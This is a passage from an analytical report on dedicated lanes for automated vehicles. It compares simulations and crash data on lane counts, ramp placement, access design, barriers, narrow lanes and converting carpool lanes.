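A shorter headway raises the reserved lane's capacity, but it then takes more automated vehicles to fill the lane, so this doesn't solve the problem on roads with few lanes. In Hussain and colleagues' most optimistic scenario, with 0.3 seconds between automated vehicles, reserving the first lane became worthwhile at a higher share of automated vehicles than in their other scenarios, and the best number of reserved lanes was sometimes one or two lower.

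### Simulations of two and four lanes

Few researchers have compared roads of different widths in the same simulation. Talebpour, Mahmassani and Elfar (2017) did so in *Investigating the Effects of Reserved Lanes for Autonomous Vehicles on Congestion*, using a real four-lane segment of motorway in Chicago and an invented two-lane segment with an on-ramp. Reserving one lane began to improve throughput when AVs exceeded 50% of traffic on the two-lane road and 30% on the four-lane road.

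Both lane counts are almost certainly per direction. If the two-lane segment had one lane each way, reserving one would have left other drivers in that direction without a lane. For Chicago, FHWA's *Chapter 6. Case Study* describes a test of the same group's simulation program on the four eastbound main lanes of a 3.5-mile (5.6 km) stretch of Interstate 290.

Talebpour and colleagues combined two questions: whether automated vehicles must use the reserved lane, and whether they may drive themselves outside it. Razmi Rad and colleagues list the results:

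| Reserved lane | Automated driving in other lanes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Allowed | More congestion, with shock waves from lane changes |
| Mandatory | Not allowed | More congestion and shock waves, but a shorter average travel time |
| Optional | Allowed | Less congestion and the most reliable travel times |

When 70% of vehicles were automated and AVs could choose whether to use the reserved lane, each ordinary lane carried 200 more vehicles per hour than on the road without a reserved lane. This agrees with the arithmetic, in which a reserved lane still helps at high AV shares if AVs don't have to stay in it.

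The thresholds of 50% and 30% are also close to the calculated 59% and 28%, though the agreement may be partly luck. In FHWA's account of the simulation program, automated vehicles have no data link. They rely on radar with a range of 90 metres and drive slowly enough to stop if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. If the 2017 study used the same vehicles, they would follow a human-driven car about as closely as they follow each other, so grouping them should add no capacity. The benefit would have to come from steadier traffic, which average headways do not reflect.

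The break-even share also depends on what the reserved lane is compared with. If cars may drive themselves only in the reserved lane, as in the NCHRP study, then without that lane everyone drives by hand and the road's capacity is 2,000*n*. The reserved lane then breaks even at an even lower share, 1 / *n*.

### Two lanes with traffic lights

Mohajerpoor and Ramezani studied only the two-lane case, on a road that leads to traffic lights. They compared four ways of using the lanes and calculated the total delay for each. With the vehicles in random order, the best choice depended on the AV share:

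| AV share | Lane use with the least delay |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% | One lane for human drivers only, one mixed |
| 50% to 65% | One lane for automated vehicles only, one for human drivers only |
| Above 65% | One lane for automated vehicles only, one mixed |

Mohajerpoor and Ramezani found that leaving both lanes mixed was never more than about 2% worse than the best choice. If automated vehicles could find each other and form platoons in mixed lanes, mixing was best at every AV share. When checked against ten one-hour simulation runs, their formulas had errors under 3% with at least one mixed lane and under 8% with fully separate lanes.

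Separating the lanes too early increases delay by far more than 2%. For 1,000 vehicles per hour and an AV share of 10%, the paper's delay formula gives about 32% more delay with two separate lanes than with two mixed ones. A two-lane road therefore gains almost nothing by reserving a lane at the right time, but its delay rises sharply if it does so too early.

An earlier mathematical study of two lanes by Chen and colleagues (2017), also covered in the review by Razmi Rad and colleagues, had similar results. Giving automated vehicles one lane and human drivers the other lowered capacity until the share of automated vehicles was high enough for both lanes to be full. Below that share, Chen and colleagues preferred one mixed lane and one lane for human drivers. Above it, they preferred one mixed lane and one lane for automated vehicles.

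### Quiet hours

Capacity matters only when a road is nearly full, so the losses above exaggerate the harm at night or on a quiet Sunday. At an AV share of 10%, a reserved lane causes no queue on a two-lane road until traffic reaches 56% of the road's capacity with human drivers alone. The threshold is 74% on three lanes and 83% on four. A four-lane road would therefore be congested mainly around rush hour, while a two-lane road could be congested for much of the day.

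Suppose that traffic is at 80% of the road's capacity before a lane was reserved, busy but still moving. On the two-lane road, 2,880 human drivers per hour arrive at a lane that can carry 2,000, and the queue grows by 880 vehicles every hour. On the three-lane road, 4,320 drivers arrive at two lanes that can carry 4,000, and the queue grows by 320. On the four-lane road, 5,760 drivers fit into three lanes that can carry 6,000. By the travel-time formula that Ivanchev and colleagues used, with its common values, they take about 6% longer than in mixed traffic. The automated vehicles save about 6% of their travel time on all three roads, so only the delay to human drivers changes with the number of lanes.

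Reserving a lane only at certain hours does not solve this problem. In quiet hours the reservation does little harm, but it also adds no throughput, because the road has room to spare. Extra capacity would be useful in busy hours, but that is also when losing a lane does the most harm on a two-lane road.

### Lane changes

The calculation leaves out the lane changes that automated vehicles make to enter and leave the reserved lane. According to Ivanchev and colleagues, researchers in the PATH programme found that lane changes reduce the flow, and that a heavier flow makes lane changes take longer.

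An automated vehicle needs only one lane change to reach the reserved lane on a two-lane carriageway, compared with three on a four-lane carriageway. But on the two-lane road, the lane it crosses holds all the human drivers. At the break-even share of 59%, a full two-lane road carries 2,000 human drivers in one lane and about 2,800 automated vehicles in the other. If a tenth of the automated vehicles leave at the next exit, 280 have to cross a lane that is already full. The human drivers cannot move over to let them in, as they could on a wider road.

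Cohen and Princeton, whose study Ivanchev and colleagues describe, found that a dedicated lane can also create a bottleneck where the excluded vehicles have to move out of it. When traffic exceeds the capacity of the remaining lanes, the queue can block even the vehicles allowed in the dedicated lane from reaching it. With only one ordinary lane, every automated vehicle joining from a ramp has to wait in the same queue as the human drivers before it reaches the empty lane beside it.

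### Slow vehicles

A calculation based on headways also leaves out speed. A lane in which everyone drives at 80 km/h behind a lorry can carry about as many vehicles per hour as one in which everyone drives at 120 km/h, if each vehicle passes 1.8 seconds after the one in front. But driving 20 km takes 15 minutes at the lower speed and 10 at the higher.

On a two-lane carriageway with one lane reserved, human drivers can no longer overtake. Every car that catches up with a slow lorry must stay behind it, even in light traffic. This may well be the strongest objection to reserving a lane on such a road, and no gain in capacity offsets it. With three lanes, people can still pass, though a lorry slowly overtaking another blocks both ordinary lanes for a while. With four lanes, the problem mostly goes away.

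The authority could let human drivers enter the reserved lane to overtake, but that would bring back the cut-ins in front of platoons that the lane is supposed to prevent. Automated vehicles can also get stuck behind a slow vehicle in their own lane, however many lanes the road has. If use of the lane is optional, they can pull out to pass, but on a two-lane road they would have to move into the lane with the lorries.

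### Lane closures

Roads also lose lanes temporarily, when a work crew, a crash or a broken-down car blocks one. *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (Dehman and Farooq, 2021) cites FHWA estimates that construction causes about 10% of road delay in the United States and traffic incidents cause another 25%. Much of this delay comes from blocked lanes.

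A four-lane carriageway with one lane closed can still have a dedicated lane and leave two for everyone else. Dehman and Farooq suggest putting the dedicated lane on the far left of such a work zone, away from the ramps. If the closure is on the left, they would shift the dedicated lane sideways, so that the closure reduces the number of ordinary lanes instead.

When one lane of a two-lane carriageway closes, the authority has to suspend the reservation or stop the human drivers. If the closure is planned, the authority has time to change the signs. After a crash, human drivers would have to enter the reserved lane at once, among platoons of automated vehicles travelling at headways of less than a second, and somebody would have to tell both groups that the rule had changed.

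### Roads with enough lanes

Dehman and Farooq cite studies that put the minimum for a dedicated lane at a 20% AV share and four lanes. Designers in the 1990s also needed four lanes. By the arithmetic here, reserving a lane on a four-lane section at a 20% share would still reduce capacity by about 8%. At a 30% share, a four-lane section would gain slightly, while a three-lane section would lose 9% and a two-lane section 32%.

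Most roads have only one lane each way, so they have none to reserve for automated vehicles. Many motorways outside large cities have two each way. The roads suited to a dedicated lane are mainly busy urban motorways, and researchers have mostly simulated those. Apart from the hypothetical segment in Talebpour and colleagues' study, nearly all the motorway simulations that give the share of automated vehicles at which a dedicated lane breaks even used three or more lanes. Their results are weak evidence about a two-lane motorway between two towns.

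The number of lanes also changes along a motorway. Where three lanes narrow to two, the authority must either leave human drivers a single lane or end the reserved lane there. If it ends the reserved lane, up to 4,000 automated vehicles per hour have to merge with other traffic where the road loses a lane and jams tend to begin.

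## Where would the lane go, and how would vehicles get in and out?

Engineers worked out most of the possible layouts in the 1990s, for the Automated Highway System. In the typical design, the automated lane ran beside the median, with a transition lane between it and ordinary traffic. The driver of an automated vehicle steered into the transition lane by hand. After passing an equipment check there, the vehicle switched to automated driving and moved into the automated lane. To leave, it followed the same steps in reverse. Vehicles without automation could use neither lane. According to Razmi Rad and colleagues, the minimum of four lanes mentioned earlier consists of the automated lane, the transition lane and two lanes for everyone else.

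On a three-lane motorway, a layout that takes two lanes would leave ordinary traffic with one, where nobody could overtake, unless the authority widened the road. In 1997 Ioannou ranked the ways of finding the space from easiest to hardest: converting an existing lane, building in the median or on the shoulders, building elevated lanes, and digging a tunnel.

The transition lane uses up a lot of capacity even on a road with room for it. With the headways used so far, a lane of human drivers carries 2,000 vehicles per hour and a lane of connected automated vehicles carries 4,000. If the transition lane carries no through traffic, the road gains 2,000 vehicles per hour in the automated lane and loses 2,000 in the transition lane, so at best it carries as much as it did with human drivers alone. Mixed traffic carries more than that at any AV share. The layout is worthwhile only if platoons are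 much denser, and the consortium of the 1990s expected automated lanes to carry up to 11,000 vehicles per hour.

The transition lane gives people time to hand over control and take it back. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), cited by Razmi Rad and colleagues, tested 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers needed between 2.8 and 23.8 seconds to switch the automation on after the car offered to take over. At 100 km/h, the slowest driver would have travelled about 660 metres in that time. Taking control back took 4.5 seconds on average, and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were busy with another task. The effects of automated driving can last much longer. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Skottke and colleagues, people who had been driven at a headway of 0.3 seconds followed more closely than usual for up to 10 km after they took over again.

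More recent studies mostly leave the transition lane out. Their automated vehicles move straight from an ordinary lane into the dedicated one.

### Beside the median or beside the ramps

If the dedicated lane is beside the median, automated vehicles have to cross the other lanes to reach it. If it is beside the ramps, human drivers have to cross it to enter or exit the highway.

Which position requires fewer lane changes depends on the number of lanes, *n*, and the AV share among joining vehicles, *p*. For every 100 joining vehicles, a lane beside the median requires 100*p*(*n* − 1) lane changes, and a lane beside the ramps requires 100(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 1 / *n*, which is 25% on four lanes and 33% on three. On a four-lane road with an AV share of 10%, the median position requires 30 lane changes and the ramp position 90. At 40%, they require 120 and 60 respectively.

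This suggests that the lane should move to the ramp side as automated vehicles become common, but some lane changes are harder than others. With the lane beside the median, automated vehicles have to find gaps among human drivers, who leave fairly long ones, whereas with the lane beside the ramps, human drivers have to find gaps in platoons whose vehicles are 0.9 seconds apart. The authority would also have to let everyone into the dedicated lane at each ramp, so the lane would not be dedicated where traffic is most disturbed. The Manchester simulation is further evidence against the ramp side, since a motorway lane there raised estimated crashes at every AV share. Most designers put the lane beside the median, but the count above is a reason to expect trouble there once the AV share is high.

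### The disturbed zone around ramps

Traffic is unsettled for some distance before and after a ramp, an effect traffic engineers call turbulence. Some drivers move over to make way for those joining, and others slow down to open a gap. Drivers about to leave change lanes early, and those who have just merged take a while to restore a comfortable headway.

*Driving behaviour at motorway ramps and weaving segments* (Van Beinum, Farah and colleagues, 2018) used helicopter footage of 14 Dutch ramps and weaving segments, each filmed for half an hour in free-flowing traffic. Vehicles joining and leaving the motorway caused most of the turbulence in the traffic. Turbulence increased with the amount of traffic and was lower where vehicles had a longer stretch to merge or leave.

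The placement of entrances to a dedicated lane depends on how far ramps disturb the traffic around them. *Macroscopic traffic flow changes around ramps* estimates this distance for three-lane Dutch motorways by comparing detector records near ramps with records from a regular stretch of road. Razmi Rad and colleagues give the distances as 900 metres after an on-ramp and 1,000 metres before an off-ramp, and recommend placing entrances outside both zones.

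On that advice, an on-ramp and the next off-ramp must be more than 1.9 km apart to leave any undisturbed road between them, and 2.5 km apart to fit an opening 600 metres long. Junctions on many urban motorways are closer together than that, and these are the busy roads where planners mostly want the lane. An automated vehicle would also have to spend at least the first 900 metres and the last 1,000 metres of its trip in ordinary traffic, which leaves at most 62% of a 5 km trip for the dedicated lane.

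These distances may be too long. Kondyli and Elefteriadou (2012), cited by Van Beinum and colleagues, observed instrumented cars and found that the disturbed zone ran from 110 metres before a ramp to 260 metres after it. The Dutch figure for exits also partly reflects the road signs, since drivers began to change lanes about 1,000 metres before an exit, between the signs at 1,200 and 600 metres. An automated vehicle that knows its route could change lanes earlier or later, so the zone might well shift as the share of automated vehicles grows.

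Even if the disturbed zone is short, vehicles need room to change lanes. Zhong and Lee (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Managed Lane Strategies*, allowed 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) for each lane change, as two earlier studies had recommended. California's guidelines call for at least 800 feet (about 240 metres). At 300 metres per lane change, a vehicle needs about 600 metres to reach the median lane on a three-lane road and 900 metres on a four-lane one.

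Separate ramps that lead directly into the dedicated lane would remove these lane changes. In the 1990s Varaiya proposed elevated ramps with at least 5 km of road at ground level between them. Zhang and colleagues also arrived at a minimum of 5 km between dedicated ramps in a 2018 simulation, cited by Zhong and Lee. Such ramps are expensive, and hazardous in regions with earthquakes. With 5 km between them, they would serve long trips much better than short ones.

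### Continuous or limited access

A road authority can let automated vehicles enter and leave the dedicated lane at any point (continuous access) or only at marked openings (limited access).

With continuous access, a car can move over as soon as it finds a gap, but it may split a platoon. If the car that cuts in has cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), the car behind can follow it with little disturbance, but if it has only ordinary adaptive cruise control, the car behind loses its data link and has to drop back. Liu and colleagues (2018) proposed allowing cars to enter only between platoons, so that platoons stay whole.

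Simulations disagree about which kind of access is better for traffic. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues (2019), a dedicated lane began to improve flow at a much lower AV share with continuous access, as mentioned earlier. Zhong (2018), in *Assessing the effectiveness of managed lane strategies*, found the opposite order:

| | Continuous access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: flow improves from an AV share of | 15–20% | 30–35% |
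| Zhong: throughput improves from | 26% | 22% |
| Zhong: travel time improves from | 30% | 28% |

These numbers come from the review by Razmi Rad and colleagues, who suggest that the studies' results differ because their roads had different lengths and numbers of lanes. The last figure in the table, 28%, is doubtful because another table in the same review gives about 38%.

A year later Zhong and Lee compared the two again on Interstate 66 in Virginia, with four lanes and Level 3 cars with CACC. They scored each layout against the existing road and its carpool lane on traffic flow, safety, fairness and fuel use. Limited access never scored higher than continuous access. At an AV share of 30%, continuous access was slightly better than the existing road and limited access was clearly worse. However, more of the automated cars drove in platoons with limited access at nearly every AV share between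 20% and 50%.

Zhong and Lee recommend a dedicated lane once the AV share exceeds 40%, mainly because it helps platoons form. Their traffic results do not support this very well, since letting automated cars use all four lanes gave the highest average speed over the whole road at every share they tested, up to 55%. The simulated automated cars kept a time gap of 1 second inside a platoon and 1.2 seconds behind a human driver, so joining a platoon saved little road space. With shorter gaps inside platoons, the extra platoons that limited access produced might also have raised throughput.

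### Crashes on California's carpool lanes

Real crash records exist for both kinds of access, though only from carpool lanes. Northern California mostly built carpool lanes with continuous access. Southern California mostly built lanes with limited access, set apart by a painted buffer. Jang, Ragland and Chan (2009), in *A Comparative Safety Study of Limited versus Continuous Access*, compared collisions during peak hours from 1999 to 2003. On eight routes, four of each type, they could also account for the amount of traffic:

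| Collisions per million vehicle miles | Continuous access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Carpool lane | 0.59 | 1.43 |
| Lane next to it | 2.53 | 3.06 |

Limited access was therefore not the safer design, although preventing crashes was one reason for choosing it. Razmi Rad and colleagues write in the text of their review that this research found limited access safer, but their table correctly shows the opposite. The journal paper they cite, *Safety Performance of High-Occupancy Vehicle (HOV) Facilities*, also reports higher collision rates with limited access.

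Traffic volume, congestion and shoulder width did not explain the difference. But the two designs are mostly in different halves of the state, so something else about southern roads or drivers could be responsible. Jang and colleagues did not study any road before and after a change from one design to the other. Across the state, the carpool lane and the lane next to it together had about the same number of fatal and injury collisions per mile and hour under both designs.

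CMF Clearinghouse's *Convert continuous access HOV lanes to limited-access (HOV and left lane crashes)*, an entry in an American database of road safety measures, estimates from the California research that the conversion multiplies crashes by 1.54. The standard error is 1.06, so the conversion could actually reduce crashes.

Limited access lanes had proportionally more rear-end collisions, 75% of the total compared with 66%, and fewer sideswipes. Jang and colleagues think drivers who cannot leave the lane have less room to manoeuvre when a queue forms ahead. Connected automated vehicles would probably avoid many of these collisions because they receive the braking signal at once, so limited access may be less of a disadvantage in a dedicated lane.

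Jang and colleagues examined 24 carpool-lane openings and found that three had significantly more collisions than average. All three were a quarter of a mile (400 metres) long, lay within 0.3 miles (500 metres) of a ramp, and had heavier carpool-lane traffic than usual. Three cases are too few to show which of these features was responsible, and across all 24 openings the distance to the nearest ramp had no clear relation to collisions. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in flow between openings of 600, 800 and 1,000 metres, but all of these are longer than the three high-collision openings in California. The cautious conclusion is that openings should be long and away from ramps, which is difficult where junctions are close together.

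### Paint, buffer or barrier

The 1990s consortium described separating the dedicated lane from the others with a painted line, a buffer of empty pavement, or a physical barrier such as a concrete wall.

| | Painted line | Buffer | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra width | Almost none | 0.6 to 4.3 m | The barrier and a margin on each side |
| Entering at any point | Possible | Possible in principle, usually forbidden | Impossible |
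| Reservation for part of the day | Easy | Possible | Impractical |
| Leaving in an emergency | At any point | At any point | Only at an opening |
| Keeping human drivers out | Depends on drivers obeying | Depends on drivers obeying | Most effective |

The widest buffer is wider than a lane, which defeats the purpose of converting an existing lane. Narrower lanes could free some of the width, at least for vehicles that steer accurately.

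Barriers discourage drivers from leaving their lane. In a simulator experiment by Awan and colleagues (2018), described by Razmi Rad and colleagues, people drove in an express lane that an accident had closed. They were less likely to cross into the other lanes when the lanes were separated by plastic posts and a strip of vegetation or grass than when there was only a painted marking. Barriers could therefore help keep human drivers out of a platoon lane, but people may also stay in a lane that is blocked. Physical separation may also make drivers in the next lane less likely to copy the platoons' short headways.

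The ends of a barrier are dangerous. In 1995 Tsao and colleagues simulated a 10 km motorway with one automated lane, one transition lane and one ordinary lane, with a 100-metre gap in the barrier every kilometre. More crashes happened near the start of each barrier section than on the same road without barriers. At 100 km/h a car passes a 100-metre gap in 3.6 seconds, and it can hit the end of the barrier if it hasn't finished changing lanes by then. A longer gap would give cars more time, but it would also leave more of the lane open to human drivers.

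Hearne (1998) found that 91% of crashes in barrier-separated carpool lanes in 1994 and 1995 were rear-end collisions, sideswipes or collisions with the barrier. He estimated that automation could in theory eliminate 93% to 97% of crashes by removing human error. That is an upper limit, because it leaves out the errors that automated vehicles make.

On a narrow road, widening the buffer means narrowing the shoulder or the lane. Jang, Kang and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Section Designs for the Safety Performance of Buffer-Separated ... lanes*, estimated how each of these widths affects crashes, using data from 13 routes in Southern California. In their model, doubling the shoulder width reduces non-injury crashes in the carpool lane by about 24%. Buffer width had no statistically significant effect in either lane.

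They then used the model to divide the available width on Interstate 680 near San Francisco, and the result was to move width from the shoulder to the buffer, even though only the shoulder had a significant effect. This is probably because the model adds up crashes in both lanes. The lane next to the carpool lane has far more of them, so even a small and uncertain benefit from the buffer there outweighs the loss of shoulder. An authority with little space should probably give the shoulder more weight than this calculation does, especially since vehicles also stop there when they break down.

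### Breakdowns, rescue and snow

When an automated vehicle develops a fault and has to stop, it can cross the ordinary lanes to the outer shoulder if it can still drive and only a painted line or buffer separates its lane from the others. If the lane has a barrier and no shoulder, the vehicle has to stop in the lane, blocking the traffic behind it.

Suppose such a lane carries 2,000 vehicles per hour at 100 km/h and has openings every 2 km, the minimum distance in one of Varaiya's designs. If a car breaks down just before an opening, about 40 vehicles are in the stretch behind it. Only those are trapped if the operator closes the previous opening at once, but otherwise another 33 arrive every minute. At seven metres per stopped car, the queue fills the stretch in less than nine minutes, with about 285 vehicles in it. A dedicated lane with a barrier therefore needs a way to detect a stopped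 vehicle and turn others away within a minute or two. The data link that allows short headways could do this, as long as the broken-down vehicle can still transmit.

Rescuers also have trouble getting into a lane behind a barrier. A car and an ambulance side by side take up more than four metres, and a lane is usually about 3.6 metres wide, so without a shoulder an ambulance cannot pass the queue. It has to enter at the next opening and drive against the direction of traffic, or the crew has to climb over the barrier from an ordinary lane, which then has to close as well. Gates in the barrier would shorten the distance, but someone has to open them. If the lanes are separated only by a painted line, the ambulance can use whichever lane is moving.

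Snow causes trouble for every type of separation. Ploughs push it sideways, usually across the carriageway to the shoulder. A barrier blocks that path, so the crew has to clear the dedicated lane separately and needs somewhere to put the snow. A shoulder beside the median could hold some of it, but that shoulder would no longer be free for breakdowns. Paint does not obstruct the plough, but snow covers it, along with the lane markings that many automated vehicles use to steer. The operator may then have to suspend the reservation until the road is clear, in weather when many automated vehicles could not drive themselves anyway.

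### Road works

When a lane is closed for repairs, human drivers have to merge into the next one. Dehman and Farooq point out that if long platoons are traveling there, drivers may not find a gap, and a queue builds up behind the closure. They suggest keeping platoons in the lanes farthest from the closure.

How drivers merge also affects the platoons. A zipper merge, in which vehicles from two lanes take turns where the lanes join, breaks up each platoon. Early merging keeps platoons together but does not work well in heavy traffic, because the queue just forms further back. Dehman and Farooq describe a third method, in which traffic lights on the motorway just before the works let one lane go at a time. If the lights stay green for long enough, a whole platoon can start up and pass through together.

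A dedicated lane beside the median also needs repairs. For closures on that side, Dehman and Farooq propose moving the dedicated lane sideways, which works where the separation is paint. With a concrete barrier, the crew would have to move the barrier first, or close the dedicated lane and send its vehicles into ordinary traffic at the last opening before the roadworks.

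## Can automated vehicles be given a lane without taking one from everyone else?

A reserved lane harms other drivers mainly by taking away a lane they were using. A road authority could look for the space elsewhere, such as in unused road width or a lane already closed to most drivers. It could also let other vehicles into the automated lane. Most of these options work better on wide roads.

### A narrower lane

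American motorway lanes are usually 12 feet (3.7 m) wide, about twice the width of a car, which allows for imprecise steering. If automated vehicles keep to the middle of a lane better than people do, they could use a narrower one, and an authority might fit an extra lane into an existing road. *Safety Impact Evaluation of a Narrow Automated Vehicle-Exclusive Reversible Lane* (Ghanipoor Machiani, Jahangiri and colleagues, 2021) examined this idea for Interstate 15 in San Diego.

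The California Department of Transportation runs four express lanes there for carpools and toll-paying drivers. A movable barrier divides the two directions, so the operator can provide two lanes each way, or three one way and one the other. The plan would fit a fifth lane, 9 feet (2.7 m) wide, next to the movable barrier. Only automated vehicles would use it, in whichever direction was busier. Each direction would keep two 12-foot lanes and an 8-foot shoulder.

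The plan adds a lane to the freeway, but not necessarily in the busier direction. In the researchers' simulation of southbound morning traffic, the extra lane went to the northbound side. Southbound traffic still had three lanes, but one became automated-only, so human drivers in the rush-hour direction lost a lane.

Human drivers could spare the space because the road was not full. Southbound traffic ranged from 2,500 to 3,500 vehicles per hour and moved at more than 70 mph (113 km/h). At 2,000 vehicles per lane, the two remaining lanes could have carried even the highest flow with no automated vehicles on the road. The simulation covered 7 miles (11 km), with Level 3 automated vehicles making up 15%, 30% or 45% of traffic. Adding them to the existing lanes made no measurable difference to flow. With the narrow lane, flow rose by up to 14% on some stretches, which the researchers attribute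 to shorter headways and steadier driving. Average speed fell by 2 to 8 mph (3 to 13 km/h) because the automated vehicles kept to the speed limit and only about 30% of the human drivers did. Since demand was the same in every run and never filled the road, the 14% is weak evidence of how much the lane could carry in a jam.

Automated vehicles would also have to stay inside a 9-foot lane. A car 1.8 metres wide, not counting its mirrors, has 93 cm on each side in a 12-foot lane and 47 cm in a 9-foot one. The lane-keeping systems reviewed in *Implications of a Narrow Automated Vehicle Exclusive Lane* by Ghanipoor Machiani, Ahmadi and colleagues mostly stay within the 47 cm margin. One drifted 13 cm from its path on average. But a lane also has to be wide enough for the largest errors, and another system, which usually stayed within 20 cm at high speed, was once off by 50 cm, enough to put a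 wheel over the line.

It is less certain that production cars could stay in a lane this narrow. The lane sensing in one Hyundai model works only in lanes between 10 and 15 feet wide, so it would not work in the San Diego lane. Few manufacturers publish figures for lane-keeping accuracy. The researchers also sent experts a questionnaire. Three of the 17 replies came from manufacturers and technologists, and none of those three answered the question about minimum width. The researchers then searched complaints to the US vehicle safety regulator about cars built from 2014 to 2019 and found 186 about steering or lane position. In 37% of these, the car had swerved towards another lane. Only 80 of the 186 explicitly mentioned an automated feature, so some of the faults probably had nothing to do with automation.

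The crash history of the express lanes offers some support for automation but little for the narrow lane. Police recorded 717 crashes there from 2009 to 2018. Of the vehicles involved, 55% were in crashes that police blamed on unsafe speed. Nearly all of these were rear-end collisions, which automated vehicles might well prevent. But 22% of the vehicles were in sideswipes and 16% hit an object, and a narrower lane could make these crashes more common. The researchers therefore recommend physical barriers beside the lane, but barriers take up width, which the narrow lane is meant to save.

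A 9-foot lane also has fewer other uses. American trucks can be up to 8.5 feet wide, which leaves 3 inches (8 cm) on each side. Today the express lanes open to all traffic after a major incident, but few people would be comfortable driving at speed in a lane that narrow beside a concrete barrier.

Most roads lack the spare width that Interstate 15 had between its outer walls. Suppose a two-lane carriageway has 12-foot lanes, a 10-foot outer shoulder and a 4-foot inner one. Narrowing both lanes to 11 feet frees only 2 of the 9 feet needed for the new lane, so the other 7 must come from the shoulders, halving their combined width. A four-lane carriageway with the same shoulders would free 4 feet and lose 5 feet of shoulder. Adding the lane therefore leaves less room for breakdowns on roads with fewer lanes.

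### A lane that is already restricted

An authority that already runs a carpool or toll lane could convert it for automated vehicles. Most drivers would lose nothing directly, since they could not use the lane before, but the carpools it carried would have to travel elsewhere.

Xiao, Wang and van Arem (2020), in *Traffic Flow Impacts of Converting an HOV Lane*, simulated a morning on 20 km of State Route 99 near Sacramento, which widens from three lanes to five and has 28 ramps. The left lane is a carpool lane from 6 to 10 am. In the simulation, only cars with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) could use it during those hours, and they could also use the other lanes. The table shows the change from today's traffic, with the carpool lane and no CACC cars:

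| Share of CACC cars | Total travel time | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +42% | +110% |
| 20% | +31% | +75% |
| 30% | About the same | Slightly longer |
| 40% | −31% | −71% |
| 50% | −36% | −77% |

Carpools made up about 29% of traffic when the jams formed, so at a 30% share the new rule let in about as many vehicles as the old one. That is probably why the two lanes performed alike.

The gains at 40% and 50% overstate the benefit of converting the carpool lane, because they are measured against a road with no CACC cars. A fairer baseline would have been a road that kept the carpool lane and had the same number of CACC cars.

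Counting vehicles also overlooks the purpose of carpools, which is to move more people in fewer vehicles. If each carpool carries two people and every other car carries one, carpools that make up 29% of vehicles carry 45% of travellers. Replacing them with an equal number of automated cars, each carrying one person, would give the faster lane to half as many people.

In the simulation, the CACC lane also created a hazard. At low shares, it flowed freely beside a jam, in places up to 100 km/h faster than the next lane. A car moving over from the queue would enter traffic that had little time to slow down. At higher shares, the jam spread into the CACC lane as cars entering and leaving forced others to brake, although the lane was below capacity.

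In Minneapolis, the conversion helped at a much lower share of automated vehicles. Roads & Bridges, a trade magazine, describes a simulation of 4.5 miles (7.2 km) of Interstate 35W, where a MnPASS express lane admits carpools and solo drivers who pay. The simulation used evening traffic from 2017. The existing lane gave higher speeds and less delay when connected and automated vehicles made up less than 15% of traffic, and an automated-only lane did better above that. The modellers assumed that about 20% of vehicles could use the existing lane. In both cities, then, the conversion began to help once there were roughly as many automated vehicles as the lane had previously admitted.

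The Minnesota result also depends on assumptions that favour the dedicated lane. The modellers expected a lane of platoons to carry 3,000 to 3,300 vehicles per hour, but expected mixed lanes to gain no capacity until automated vehicles dominate them. Near the junction with Highway 62, where drivers cross each other's paths, capacity was 1,700 to 1,900 vehicles per hour per lane. Converting a lane made the conflict between crossing vehicles worse when few vehicles were automated.

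The NCHRP study simulated two roads where carpool lanes exist or were planned. On 13 miles (21 km) of Interstate 66 in Virginia, peak traffic had one carpool lane, two or three general-purpose lanes and a shoulder that opened to traffic. On 8.5 miles (14 km) of US-101 south of San Francisco, vehicles with at least two people made up 15% to 25% of traffic. The conclusions, published by the National Academies, recommend sharing the lane with carpools when about 10% of vehicles are automated, reserving it for automated vehicles at 20% to 45%, and having no reserved lane above 50%. At a low share, an exclusive lane significantly benefited its users but left other drivers worse off. Its traffic also moved about 30 mph (48 km/h) faster than traffic in the next lane, a difference that calls for a physical barrier. At high shares the difference was 10 to 15 mph, and a painted double line was enough.

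According to the U.S. DOT's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) and Dynamic Speed Harmonization (DSH) applications* (2018), combining CACC with advisory speeds meant to smooth out jams cut fuel use on Interstate 66 by more than 16% when 25% of cars were equipped. The advisory speeds alone raised fuel use by nearly 20%, so the saving depended on cars following one another closely.

Converting carpool lanes is of little use on two-lane motorways, where reserving a lane disrupts other traffic most. These roads seldom have a carpool lane, because creating one would have left ordinary traffic with a single lane.

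### A lane shared with carpools or buses

At low AV shares, an authority can let automated vehicles share the existing carpool lane with carpools. This adds little capacity to the lane, but it draws cars out of the crowded lanes.

Suppose a four-lane road carries 7,000 vehicles per hour, 15% of them carpools with human drivers and 10% connected automated vehicles. If only carpools may use the left lane, the other three lanes carry 5,950 vehicles per hour and are almost full. Admitting the automated vehicles to the left lane reduces that to 5,250. The left lane then carries 1,750 vehicles per hour, 40% of them automated, and the formula for random order puts its capacity at about 2,170. Headways hardly shorten, so the gain comes mainly from moving 700 vehicles per hour into unused space.

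On this road, the shared lane is full once automated vehicles reach about 19% of traffic. After that, the authority must require more people per carpool, ban carpools from the lane or turn some automated vehicles away. This fits NCHRP's advice to stop sharing the lane when automated vehicles make up between 10% and 20% of traffic. Zhong and Lee set a higher limit, recommending priority access to an existing managed lane while automated vehicles are below 40% of traffic. Where no such lane exists, they recommend letting automated vehicles mix across all lanes below 30%.

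Guo and Ma, in *Leveraging existing High-Occupancy Vehicle lanes for mixed-autonomy traffic management*, simulated a shared lane on Interstate 66 and found it beneficial even when few vehicles were connected. The simulated Level 1 cars kept a gap of 0.7 seconds in platoons and changed lanes, when they could, to make room for vehicles joining the motorway. When a car couldn't change lanes, it or the car behind it slowed down. With many such cars, the road could handle more than 130% of its existing traffic. Close following contributed more to this than cooperative merging or advisory speeds, so most of the gain came from the vehicles rather than from the rule about who may use the lane.

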